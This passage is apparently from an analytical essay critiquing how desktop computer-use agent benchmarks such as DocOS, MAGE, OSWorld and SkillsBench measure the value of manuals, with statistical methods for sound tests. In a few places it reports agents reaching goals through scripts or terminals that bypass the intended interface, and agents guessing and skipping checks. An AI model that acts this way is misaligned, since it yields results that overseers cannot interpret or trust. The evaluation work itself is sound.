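Benchmark designers should publish the token count of the instruction, the documentation and the fixed text for each task, and name the tokenizer they used. They should also state which earlier steps and screenshots the agent keeps. For each attempt, they should report the longest prompt, the total number of tokens and the number of model calls. With these figures, other researchers could check whether agents fail more often on tasks with long manual pages when the number of actions needed is the same.

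Even then, long pages may describe harder functions. An experiment that changes only the text would avoid this problem. For the Zotero task, all versions would use the same library, instruction and step budget, with different documentation:

| Version | Documentation |
|---|---|
| Page alone | Zotero's page on duplicate detection |
| Neutral text added | the same page and 20,000 tokens on unrelated subjects |
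| Competing text added | the same page and 20,000 tokens that include procedures for deleting duplicates and menus from older versions |

The relevant page should be in the same place in both long versions, because its position can affect the result. If only the competing text lowers success, the designer should remove outdated or conflicting instructions before trying to reduce length. If the neutral text lowers it too, length probably matters by itself. The designer must also check that the added text doesn't push earlier screenshots out of the agent's history, since the agent would then lose information as well as gain text.

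One attempt per version isn't enough, because an agent can complete a task once and fail it the next time, even with the same model. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) point this out in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. They ran OSWorld tasks repeatedly and compared results task by task, an approach that would suit this experiment too.

Detecting a small effect also requires enough tasks. Suppose the added text lowers success by 5 percentage points, and 15% of tasks succeed in one version and fail in the other. With one attempt at each version of a task, a designer would need about 470 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. DocOS has enough tasks, but the 247 goals in Spider2-V would be too few without repeated attempts.

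## Measuring how much the manual helps

An agent can fail a manual-based task because it doesn't know the procedure or because it can't carry it out. Researchers can separate these causes by running the same tasks with different documentation:

| Condition | What the agent gets | Why it may still fail |
|---|---|---|
| No document | only the instruction | missing knowledge, poor execution |
| Found document | the page it reached in its own search | failed search, poor execution |
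| Oracle document | the correct documentation, from the researchers | poor execution |

The gain from the first condition to the second is the benefit of the documentation an agent finds for itself, minus any harm from wrong pages. The gain from the second to the third is the performance the agent loses by searching poorly. If the agent fails a task even with the oracle document, it misunderstood the text or couldn't operate the software, or the task or its checker is defective. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) uses the same three conditions for skills, which are written instructions that an agent can load when it needs them.

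A simple model turns the results into estimates. Suppose an agent knows the procedure for a share $k$ of the tasks and can carry out a share $e$ of the procedures it knows. If the two are independent and the oracle document supplies all the missing knowledge, then:

$$P_{\text{none}} = k\,e \qquad\qquad P_{\text{oracle}} = e \qquad\qquad k = \frac{P_{\text{none}}}{P_{\text{oracle}}}$$

An agent that completes 30% of the tasks without a document and 40% with the oracle document would know 75% of the procedures ($k = 0.75$) and could carry out 40% of them. But an agent that ignores every document gets the same score in both conditions, so the formula gives $k = 1$ even if the agent knows very little. A small gain can mean that the agent already knew the procedures or that it can't use a manual.

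### Gains of a few tasks in DocOS

Liu and colleagues ran all three conditions:

| Agent | No document | Found document | Oracle document |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 16.70% | 17.31% | 17.98% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 10.18% | 10.96% | 12.04% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 5.27% | 5.58% | 5.81% |
| GELab-Zero-4B-preview | 4.25% | 4.36% | 4.83% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.01% | 4.23% | 4.44% |
| Aguvis-7B | 1.91% | 1.95% | 2.10% |

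They emphasize relative gains with found documents, such as 3.65% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B and 7.66% for MAI-UI-8B, and call documents "a critical bridge for accurate task execution". In absolute terms, UI-TARS-1.5-7B gained 0.61 percentage points, about three tasks in 520. The standard error of a single success rate at this model's level is 1.6 points.

The no-document and oracle rates may not come from the same tasks. Aguvis-7B gained 0.04 points and GELab-Zero-4B-preview 0.11, both less than the 0.12 points that one task is worth in the full collection of 817. Liu and colleagues must therefore have used different numbers of tasks in the two conditions, unless they averaged several runs. For the four agents whose main results fit 520 attempts, none of the no-document or oracle rates matches a whole number of successes in 520. A slightly different mix of tasks could produce gains this small. For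 UI-TARS-1.5-7B, replacing 18 hard tasks with 18 easy ones would raise the rate by 0.6 points.

All six agents improved with found documents and improved again with oracle documents, which is the best evidence that the effect is real. If documents made no difference, all six would improve in only one of 64 such comparisons. However, a slightly easier set of tasks would also have raised all six scores.

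Liu and colleagues' results support only one of the two bottlenecks they identify, which is carrying out the manual's instructions. The other is finding the right page. The agents were bad at searching, but giving them the correct documentation raised their scores by at most 1.08 points. Even then, UI-TARS-1.5-7B failed 82% of the tasks and Qwen3-VL-8B failed 96%.

They also compare agents by their relative gains from the oracle document. GELab-Zero-4B-preview gained 10.8%, which they take as a sign that it follows instructions well and mainly lacked the right information. UI-TARS-1.5-7B gained 3.9%, so they suspect it has trouble processing long documents. But in percentage points, GELab-Zero-4B-preview gained less (0.47) than UI-TARS-1.5-7B (0.67). Its relative gain looks large only because its starting score was so low.

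If only the right page helps, the gain from searching should equal the gain from the oracle document multiplied by the share of tasks for which the model found the right page. Qwen3-VL-8B found it for 42% of the tasks, so its gain should be 0.42 × 0.43, or 0.18 points, close to the observed 0.22. UI-TARS-1.5-7B found it for only 2.5%, so its gain should be 0.025 × 1.28, or 0.03 points, but the observed gain was 0.61. The other 0.58 points came from different pages, a different set of tasks or chance.

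For UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the formula for $k$ gives 93%. The model may have already learned nearly all the procedures it was able to carry out, or it may have made little use of the documents. We can't tell which from these results.

The oracle condition may also favor the agents slightly. Liu and colleagues describe the oracle document as "ground-truth instructions", and their judge counts how many ground-truth steps an agent completes. If these are the same list, the oracle document gives the agent every step the judge will check, including steps that don't affect the result.

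### Manual or plan in MAGE

The gains in MAGE are much larger, but the agent doesn't read the manual itself. A retrieval program selects the five sections that best match the instruction. A planning model, Qwen3.6 with 27 billion parameters, reads them along with the first screenshot and writes a numbered plan. The agent, UI-TARS-1.5 with 7 billion parameters, then follows the plan. Yoon and colleagues varied the planner's reading material on the 47 LibreOffice Calc tasks in OSWorld, using an agent they had already trained on tasks from the manual:

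| What the planner received | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Five best-matching sections | 34.0% | 16 (average of five runs) |
| Three best-matching sections | 27.7% | 13 |
| Best-matching section only | 25.5% | 12 |
| Ten best-matching sections | 25.5% | 12 |
| Five random sections | 27.7% | 13 |
| Sections ranked 6 to 10 | 14.9% | 7 |
| Five best sections of the 2010 manual | 25.5% | 12 |
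| Five best from 75% of the 2021 manual | 25.5% | 12 |
| Five best from 50% of the 2021 manual | 21.3% | 10 |
| Five best from 25% of the 2021 manual | 17.0% | 8 |
| Nothing (the agent had no plan) | 14.9% | 7 |

One task is worth 2.1 points, and every row except the first is a single run. The success rate with the five best sections had a standard deviation of 3.7 points between runs. If the other conditions vary as much, a gap of 8.5 points, such as the one between five and ten sections, would occur by chance about one time in ten, and the 19-point gap between the full system and an agent without a plan less than one time in a hundred. Yoon and colleagues chose five sections as their standard setting because it did best on these same tasks, so its score is probably a little too high.

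Much of the gain seems to come from having a plan at all. When the planner was given five random sections of the manual, it had little relevant information, but the agent still completed 13 tasks instead of 7, which is two-thirds of the full gain. The planner is almost four times as large as the agent and probably has enough knowledge of spreadsheets to write a useful plan without the manual.

The obvious missing condition is a plan written without any manual. Yoon and colleagues report this for only one task, which the agent also completed. A complete test would cross the two factors:

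| | Without the manual | With the manual |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent alone** | the agent's own ability | whether the agent can use the manual |
| **Agent with a planner** | the value of the planner's own knowledge | the full system |

Yoon and colleagues tested the top left and bottom right cells. The difference between the two bottom cells would show what the manual adds to a plan.

The agent did worse with sections ranked 6 to 10 than with random sections, although the ranked sections should be more relevant. The gap is only six tasks between two single runs, so it could be chance. It is also plausible that similar sections mislead the planner more than unrelated ones. A planner that has to format dates can easily ignore a section on printing, but a section on a similar function may lead it to the wrong menu. This could also explain why the agent completed just 8 tasks with a quarter of the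 manual, where the retrieval program often had to choose sections that were only close to the right one.

The test of an outdated manual is hard to interpret for the same reason. The old manual, from 2010, describes LibreOffice 3.3, while the newer one, from 2021, describes version 7.1. The agent did better with the old manual than without a plan, so Yoon and colleagues conclude that the system can still get useful guidance from it. But the agent scored slightly higher with five random sections of the newer manual, so the old manual may have given the planner no information it didn't already have.

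Yoon and colleagues also checked the plans by hand and judged 33 of the 47 helpful. The agent completed 16 tasks on average, so it must have failed at least 17 despite a helpful plan. Execution was a large part of the problem for this agent too.

Training made the plans more useful. It raised the share of tasks the agent completed with a plan from 25.5% to 34.0%, but hardly changed the share it completed without one (14.5% to 14.9%). The agent trained with plans, so it may have learned to follow them rather than to use Calc.

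### The Slack result

On the 30 Slack test tasks, the full MAGE system raised UI-TARS-1.5's score from 26.7% to 49.3% and that of a second agent, EvoCUA, from 32.7% to 51.3%. Yoon and colleagues ran every version five times. Based on their standard deviations, the 95% intervals are about 8 to 37 percentage points for the first gain and 9 to 29 for the second.

So the gains are very unlikely to be due to chance variation between runs. But the intervals apply only to these 30 tasks, and the gains could be quite different on another set of Slack tasks. Each gain also combines the effects of training, the planner and the manual, which Yoon and colleagues didn't test separately on Slack.

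UI-TARS-1.5 gained about twice as much on Slack as on the five OSWorld applications, where it rose from 36.8% to 47.3%. Yoon and colleagues suggest that this is because the agents' training data included little about Slack. Their explanation is plausible, since a manual should help most with unfamiliar software, but a planner with better knowledge of Slack than the agent would also produce a larger gain there.

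### Stronger agents gain less

Cao and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2024 on some of the Spider2-V tasks. Adding four retrieved passages to the prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate from 11.4% to 14.4%. Drawing numbered labels on the buttons and fields in the screenshot raised it to 15.6%. The labels only help the agent click in the right place, so carrying out the steps was at least as big a problem as knowing them.

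Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, gave three models a tutorial for each of 360 OSWorld tasks. These are the averages of three runs with a budget of 50 steps. The last column applies the formula for $k$ from the start of this section:

| Model | Without tutorial | With tutorial | Gain (points) | Estimated share of procedures known |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
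| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.5% | 45.6% | 11.1 | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.9% | 51.7% | 6.8 | 87% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 68.2% | 2.5 | 96% |

The tutorial eliminated 17% of the weakest model's failures and 7% of the strongest model's. The strongest model had less room to improve, but that explains only part of why the tutorial helped it less. Stronger models probably already know more of the procedures.

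Qwen3-VL-8B gained 11 points in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues but only 0.4 from the oracle document in DocOS. The tasks and the agents built around the model were different. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B only had to describe an action, such as clicking a red button, and a second model found the coordinates. If the DocOS agent often clicked in the wrong place, better instructions would have helped it little. Manuals may therefore help most when an agent can operate the software reasonably well but doesn't know the procedure.

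The tutorials were also much closer to the tasks than an ordinary manual page is. For 110 tasks, a person found an online tutorial and confirmed that following it completed the task. For the other 250, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the web, looked at the first screenshot and wrote a tutorial that mentioned the actual files and menus. Some of the gain may come from a second model's knowledge, as with MAGE's planner.

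Raw documentation has a weaker record. Fu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TutorialGUI*, tested GPT-5.5 on 169 tasks in six scientific applications, with three runs per task and equal weight for each application:

| Help for GPT-5.5 | Average success rate |
|---|---:|
| None | 19.9% |
| Passages retrieved from the tutorials | 24.6% |
| Explanations and procedures extracted from the tutorials | 25.9% |
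| The same, with procedures tested in the application first | 29.9% |
| The same, with further procedures that the system discovered itself | 48.2% |

The 4.6-point gain from retrieved passages came entirely from KAlgebra, a program for calculations and graphs, where the success rate rose from 12.9% to 40.9%. Across the other five applications, the average success rate was 21.3% both with and without the passages. In the mapping program GRASS GIS, the success rate fell from 12.7% to 8.8%.

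Testing the procedures helped because tutorials written for people often leave out small steps or start with the right file already open. The largest gain, from 29.9% to 48.2%, came from procedures the system worked out by trying related functions in the software. These procedures go beyond the tutorials, so the final score is weak evidence of how useful the tutorials were.

Fu and colleagues also tested explanations alone, such as what a setting means or when to use a function, without any procedures. GPT-5.5 completed 32.4% of the tasks with these explanations, slightly more than when it also had the tested tutorial procedures. Most of that difference comes from GRASS GIS, but the result still suggests that designers lose useful information when they keep only pages with numbered steps, as Liu and colleagues did for DocOS.

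In *A Decade in a Day*, Wu, Tao and Guo (2026) found that giving agents official documentation did not consistently help them. They tested four models on 368 tasks in eight desktop applications, providing local copies of the documentation and telling the agents to consult it when uncertain. With the documentation, one model scored 1.4 points higher and the other three scored between 1.1 and 1.9 points lower. The agents wrote code instead of using the graphical interface, and those without the extra documentation still had some built-in reference material. In the two models examined more closely, the share of tokens spent on exploring and reading rose by about eight percentage points. Wu and colleagues suggest that some of the documentation was irrelevant or described another version of the software.

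### From ideal guidance to a real search

Agents can do much better with ideal guidance than with realistic guidance. In *SkillsBench* (2026), agents scored an average of 16.6 points higher when given skills that people selected for the task. Concise procedures worked better than exhaustive documentation.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, a different team from the one behind DocOS, removed the ideal conditions one at a time. They ran 84 SkillsBench tasks three times in each condition. Claude Opus 4.6 had these results:

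| Condition | Success rate | Change (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| The agent must load the skills made for the task | 55.4% | |
| The agent decides whether to load them | 51.2% | −4.2 |
| The researchers add irrelevant skills | 43.5% | −7.7 |
| The agent has to search about 34,000 skills | 40.1% | −3.4 |
| The collection no longer contains the skills made for the task | 38.4% | −1.7 |
| No skills | 35.4% | −3.0 |

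The agent gained 20 points when it was forced to load the right skills, but only 3 when it had to use the skills a realistic search found. Some of the original skills nearly spelled out the solution, so the 20-point gain overstates how much a general manual could help. Two weaker models did slightly worse with poorly matched skills than with none. Liu, Ji and colleagues think these models spent effort following unhelpful instructions.

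Most of these are not GUI tasks, but the design would suit manuals well. DocOS tests agents with a page they find themselves and with the correct documentation, but has no condition in between. Giving the agent the right page along with four others would show whether it fails to find the page or fails to recognize it.

### A sound test

A good test needs a control with the wrong manual page. Adding any page makes the prompt longer and may prompt the agent to work more carefully, so comparing the right page only with no page doesn't isolate its content. For the Zotero task of merging two entries, the conditions could be:

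| Condition | Documentation | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No document | none | what the agent can do alone |
| Unrelated page | how to create a bibliography | the effect of extra text |
| Similar but wrong page | how to delete entries | whether a near miss misleads the agent |
| Found page | whatever the agent finds | the agent's own search |
| Right page | how to merge duplicates | the value of the correct content |

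The pages should be about the same length. In every condition, the agent should start the task from the same snapshot and have the same step budget. The researchers should count search steps separately. If the system has a planner, they should add a plan written without documentation.

Every agent should attempt every task in every condition, so that researchers can compare results task by task. McNemar's test does this by looking only at tasks with different results in the two conditions. In this invented example, an agent attempts 200 tasks once without a document and once with the right page:

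| | Success with the page | Failure with the page | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Success without a document** | 52 | 8 | 60 |
| **Failure without a document** | 22 | 118 | 140 |
| **Total** | 74 | 126 | 200 |

The success rate rises from 30% to 37%. The page turned 22 failures into successes and 8 successes into failures, while the other 170 tasks tell us nothing about the difference. If the page had no effect, each of the 30 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With $b = 22$ and $c = 8$, the probability of a split at least this uneven is:

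$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c} \binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c} = 2\sum_{i=0}^{8} \binom{30}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.016$$

This is good evidence that the page helped. If researchers treated the two rates as coming from separate groups of tasks, the same 7-point gain would have a p-value of about 0.14.

The DocOS gains from found documents are also too small to be statistically significant on this test. Even in the most favorable case, where UI-TARS-1.5-7B gained three tasks with found documents and lost none, the p-value would be 0.25. Getting below the usual limit of 0.05 requires at least six changes, all in the same direction, and none of the six agents gained that many of the 520 tasks from found documents. If documents really add 0.6 percentage points and 5% of tasks change their result between conditions, researchers would need about 10,500 tasks for an 80% chance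 of detecting the gain.

Outside researchers can't do this analysis for DocOS from the published averages, because it requires the result of each attempt. Liu and colleagues link to a public repository, but Nguyen and colleagues write that DocOS was not publicly available when they wanted to compare their work with it.

Researchers should also repeat each attempt, calculate the agent's gain on each task and then average these gains. The standard error of the average gain is approximately:

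$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{gain}} + \frac{v_0 + v_1}{m}\right)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks, $m$ is the number of attempts at each task in each condition, and $\sigma^2_{\text{gain}}$ is the variance of the true gain across tasks. The average variances between attempts at the same task are $v_0$ without the document and $v_1$ with it. Suppose there are 200 tasks, the true gain has a standard deviation of 20 points, and $v_0$ and $v_1$ are both 0.1. The standard error is 3.5 points with one attempt per condition and 2.0 with five. More attempts can't reduce it below 1.4 points, because the 200 tasks are themselves a sample.

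When agents attempt each task more than once, researchers can resample whole tasks many times and see how much the average gain varies. The simple form of McNemar's test doesn't suit repeated attempts because attempts at the same task aren't independent.

Finally, the test should include functions released after the model's training ended, so that researchers can compare how much the manual helps with new and older functions. Suppose the right manual page raises the agent's success rate from 10% to 35% on new functions and from 40% to 48% on older ones. Gains of 25 and 8 percentage points suggest that the agent can use a manual but already knew many of the older procedures. If the gain is close to zero even on new functions, the agent probably can't follow the manual or can't operate the software well enough to benefit.

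Both groups of functions should come from the same release of the program. Wu and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41% of its tasks in an old release of the mapping program QGIS and 69% in a recent one. A change of release could easily hide the effect of the manual, since documentation makes a difference of only a point or two. New functions may also be harder or have shorter manual pages, so researchers should match the two groups by number of actions and page length.

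## What a score says about an agent's capability

UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a specialized computer-use model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), has the highest success rate in DocOS, 17.31%. The other five agents in the main results use models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues ran these models on consumer graphics cards. Models of this size are far weaker than the best commercial models, so their low scores are weak evidence of how the strongest agents would perform.

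Liu and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B. It completed 6.21% of its tasks, compared with 4.23% for the version with 8 billion parameters. If each rate is based on about 520 attempts, the difference has a standard error of 1.4 points and could be due to chance. The smaller model completed 5.13% when run in AutoGen, a framework for building agents. They conclude that their findings aren't limited to one model size or framework, but both extra runs used Qwen models, so they are weak evidence about other model families.

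Results from another benchmark show that small open models can do badly on tasks that a stronger model mostly completes. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 440 desktop tasks in 18 applications, including Godot and Zotero. Through the graphical interface, the open models EvoCUA-32B and Qwen3.5-27B completed 23.9% and 19.3% of the tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which has since had several successors, completed 59.1%. In Godot, the published rates are consistent with 4 of 19 tasks completed for EvoCUA-32B and 16 of 19 for GPT-5.4. These tasks aren't based on manuals, so we can't use the results to predict a DocOS score.

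Newer models also click more accurately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on the crowded screens of professional software. An agent that knows which menu to use still fails a manual-based task if it clicks in the wrong place.

### Current scores on desktop benchmarks

*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon as the top three models for general ability, not just computer use. Snorkel AI lists pass rates of 47.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional workflows. OpenAI reports 59.3% for the older GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark but doesn't name the version. The older model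 probably isn't better, since the tasks or grading may have changed between versions.

The best agents score close to the maximum on the short tasks of OSWorld-Verified. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results from August, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of the tasks and the best agent of any kind completed 90.2%.

Xie and colleagues measured a human success rate of 72.36% on the original OSWorld, but a higher score doesn't prove that an agent uses computers better than people do. The research group Epoch AI notes in a review of OSWorld that the human testers were college students and suspects that many were learning unfamiliar programs as they worked. The OSWorld team has also changed most of the instructions and checking programs since that measurement.

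The highest achievable score on this benchmark may be about 90%. Epoch AI found serious errors in about 10% of the tasks, and a perfect agent that failed all of these would score 90%. The real limit is uncertain because some faulty checkers accept wrong results and the OSWorld team keeps correcting tasks. Those corrections also make scores from different dates harder to compare, as do the roughly 10% of tasks that rely on live websites.

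A difference of a few points between two agents' scores may also come from how they interpret unclear instructions. In one task, the agent has to align "the first textbox" on three slides, which could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this instruction was too ambiguous to use.

OSWorld 2.0 leaves much more room for improvement. Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, lists scores for earlier models from the three leading families, among others. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints that an agent meets:

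| Model | Tester | Partial score | Tasks completed | Conditions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 77.9% | 41.7% | modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 72.6% | not listed | offline subset, best effort setting |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 70.6% | not listed | average of five runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 69.2% | not listed | offline subset, best of three runs |
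| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% | maximum effort |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% | Meta's own control software |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | the benchmark's authors | 54.8% | 20.6% | maximum effort |

Agents have improved a lot since the benchmark came out in June, when the best completion rate was 20.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises improved computer use, so the newest models may well do better still.

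The table is a poor basis for ranking the models because the companies tested them differently. Anthropic changed the tasks and the grading for Claude Fable 5.1, while OpenAI and Google used only the tasks that work without internet access. Google also reported the best of three runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three is on average about 1.7 points higher than a typical run. Differences in testing can matter as much as differences between models. Steel.dev lists partial scores for GPT-5.6 Sol from 62.6% to 65.7%, and that 3.1-point range is wider than the 2.4-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on the offline subset.

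Readers also have to check which of the two scores is being reported. Steel.dev ranks agents by partial score, whereas Epoch AI charts the share of tasks completed in full. Claude Fable 5.1 has a partial score of 77.9% and a full completion rate of 41.7%. With 108 tasks, the 95% interval around the completion rate runs from about 32% to 51%.

### A documented function and a whole job

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0 and 83.5% of those in OSWorld-Verified. Most of this gap comes from differences in the kind of work the two benchmarks contain.

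OSWorld mostly tests small pieces of work. As Epoch AI notes, Abhyankar and colleagues found that most tasks need fewer than ten steps, with a median of six. A typical task is to fill the background layer of an open image with green. About 12% of the tasks need more than 20 steps. The median task took people about two minutes, compared with about 1.6 hours in OSWorld 2.0. DocOS tasks average 6.72 steps, probably documented steps, so they are much closer in length to the original OSWorld than to OSWorld 2.0.

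In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. The instructions for the claims website are in a tutorial, and a manual-based benchmark could test whether the agent can follow them. But the agent must also:

- find the correct amount among messy receipts
- trace the order through emails and bank records
- recover employee details from an earlier report
- react to a new email that changes the task
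- notice an inconsistency and ask the user about it

A manual explains what the software does, but not what a particular employee needs to do with it today. Companies rarely publish complete workflows, since these often contain sensitive data or depend on private tools. For *OSWORLD 2.0*, annotators read official documentation to learn the software, but took the jobs from online discussions, tutorials and their own work experience. About 90% of the final tasks came from this process.

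We can't calculate an agent's success on jobs from its success on single functions. Suppose an OSWorld 2.0 job were simply 48 two-minute tasks in a row, which would take a person about 1.6 hours. If Claude Opus 4.8 had an independent 83.5% chance at each, it would complete this share of the jobs:

$$0.835^{48} \approx 0.0002$$

The calculated completion rate is 0.02%, about a thousand times lower than the observed 20.6%. To complete 20.6% of the jobs, the agent would need to succeed at about 97% of the pieces. The calculation is probably too pessimistic because defective tasks cause some of the failures in OSWorld-Verified, and an agent can sometimes correct an early mistake later in a job.

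The score also doesn't measure failures that short tasks hardly test. The agents in OSWorld 2.0 usually handled individual actions well, but forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed instead of asking the user, and skipped final checks. An agent could complete every task in DocOS and still have all these weaknesses.

On the longest workflows in *OSWORLD 2.0*, agents did many parts of the work correctly, so their partial scores stayed high, but they completed almost no tasks. A high score on single functions therefore isn't good evidence that an agent could do someone's job.

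### Scripts and command lines

An agent can often reach the goal without using the interface the manual describes. Epoch AI estimates that about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, a window for typing commands. In another 30%, an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands or short Python scripts. For example, one task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. An agent can edit the file with a script instead of using the spreadsheet program, and OSWorld's checker accepts the result.

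An agent can sometimes run code even when its setup has no separate tool for doing so. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for a spreadsheet task without such a tool. The leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5's 86.0% as a run without one, but the model may still have opened a terminal on the test computer and typed commands. We therefore can't assume that the score measures only how well the model uses menus and buttons.

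Zhou and colleagues compared the two routes more carefully. Both kinds of agent got the same goals and starting states, and the same programs checked their results. The graphical agents could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The command-line agents had to use prepared commands for each application and weren't allowed to edit the output files directly. These are the success rates on the 440 tasks:

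| Model | Graphical interface | Prepared commands |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5, repaired commands | not tested | 69.3% |

All three models tested with both the graphical interface and prepared commands did about twice as well with the graphical interface. Much of the difference came from gaps in the commands, which could meet only 37.6% of the conditions in the checking programs. When Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 repair the commands, its success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. The repairs used information from the checking programs, so the higher rate is an optimistic estimate of what better commands could achieve.

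Whether command-line or graphical agents do better depends on the task. In one task, agents had to build a diagram with four pages of labeled shapes. The command-line agents created the pages and shapes directly, while the graphical agents ran out of steps. In the audio editor Audacity, the graphical agents easily added four chapter labels through the menus. The command-line agents failed because the available commands couldn't reliably create the labels.

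Whether a script should count as a success depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. If the benchmark tests whether agents can get office work done, the script should count, because someone who wants blank cells filled probably doesn't care how the agent does it, as long as the values are right and nothing else changes. It shouldn't count in a test of whether agents can operate the spreadsheet program, since the agent may hardly have used the program. The script also doesn't show that the agent can follow the manual's procedure.

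An agent that relies on scripts may be useless on a work computer that blocks the terminal. A script that edits a program's files directly can also skip checks that the program normally makes, so the task designer should look for unwanted changes as well as the intended result.

The command line is sometimes a documented route, as in the Anki task from DocOS, whose instruction allows a terminal command. The PyCharm code extraction task is less clear. An agent could meet the goal by typing a command that rewrites the file with the right code, but the DocOS judge counts documented steps and would probably give the agent credit for very few of them.

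Designers should decide before the test which routes to completing a task count, record the route used in each attempt, and report the results for each route separately. Suppose an agent completes 120 of 200 tasks, 70 through the interface and 50 with scripts. Its overall success rate is 60%, but it has shown that it can use the interface for only 35% of the tasks. It might have been able to complete some of the 50 scripted tasks through the interface too, so 35% isn't necessarily its limit. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the test without giving the agent a terminal or any other way to run code.

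### What a manual-based score can support

The DocOS score supports a fairly narrow claim about UI-TARS-1.5-7B. With up to 15 steps to search and 50 to act, it completed about one in six of the documented functions it attempted, in the software versions on the test computer and according to a model judge. Broader claims need more evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The agent can handle other functions in the same applications | tasks chosen at random from the full manuals |
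| It can handle unfamiliar software | tests in applications that were absent from its training |
| It can use a manual | the same tasks with and without the right page |
| It can do a whole job | long workflows with missing or changing information |
| It is reliable | repeated attempts at every task |
| It does as well as a person | results from people on the same tasks, with the same help |

Written steps may save a strong agent time without having much effect on its success rate. When Zhou and colleagues added detailed steps, such as menu paths, to the instructions for 176 tasks, GPT-5.4's average time fell from 397 to 315 seconds, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, which is one more task.

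A success rate based on one attempt per task doesn't show how consistent an agent is. An agent with an 80% success rate might complete the same 80% of tasks every time, or it might have an 80% chance of completing each task on each attempt. If every task is run ten times, the first agent will complete 80% of the tasks all ten times, while the second will do so for only about 11% ($0.8^{10}$). The second agent would be much harder to rely on, because nobody could tell in advance which tasks need checking.

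The OSWorld-Verified leaderboard lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for Claude Fable 5's result, but the result comes from a single run, so the figure doesn't show how consistent the model is.

### A checklist for reading a results table

These questions apply to any benchmark of this kind. The answers are for the main results of DocOS:

| Question | Answer for DocOS |
|---|---|
| Which models did the researchers test? | Six open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and none of the leading commercial ones. |
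| How many attempts are behind each percentage? | Most likely 520 for four agents, 413 for GELab-Zero-4B-preview and 462 for Aguvis-7B. The collection has 817 tasks. |
| Are the differences larger than chance would explain? | UI-TARS-1.5-7B leads MAI-UI-8B by 6.4 points, with a standard error of 2.2, so its lead is probably real. GUI-Owl-7B leads Qwen3-VL-8B by only 1.4 points, with a standard error of 1.3. |
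| Which applications dominate the score? | PyCharm and IntelliJ IDEA supply about half of the collection. The mix among the attempted tasks is unknown. |
| What counts as success? | The stated rule is that the final state must satisfy the goal, but the printed judging prompt counts documented steps. |
| How accurate is the judge? | Liu and colleagues publish no comparison with human judges. |
| Which routes may the agent use? | It acts through the mouse and keyboard. There is no stated rule about typing commands in a terminal. |
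| Which versions of the software and manual did the agents use? | The manuals are mostly live web pages, and the software versions are mostly missing. |
| What was the step budget? | 15 steps for searching and 50 for the task. The number of attempts that reached the limit is missing. |
| How much do results vary between runs? | Liu and colleagues write that they repeated all experiments, but give neither the number of runs nor the variation. |
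| What can readers compare the score with? | The same agents without documents and with the correct document. There is no human success rate. |

Liu and colleagues could fill many of these gaps by publishing one line of data per attempt, listing the agent, task, software version, number of steps, reason the attempt ended and judge's verdict. Other researchers could then compare the agents on the same tasks and recalculate the scores without the defective tasks.
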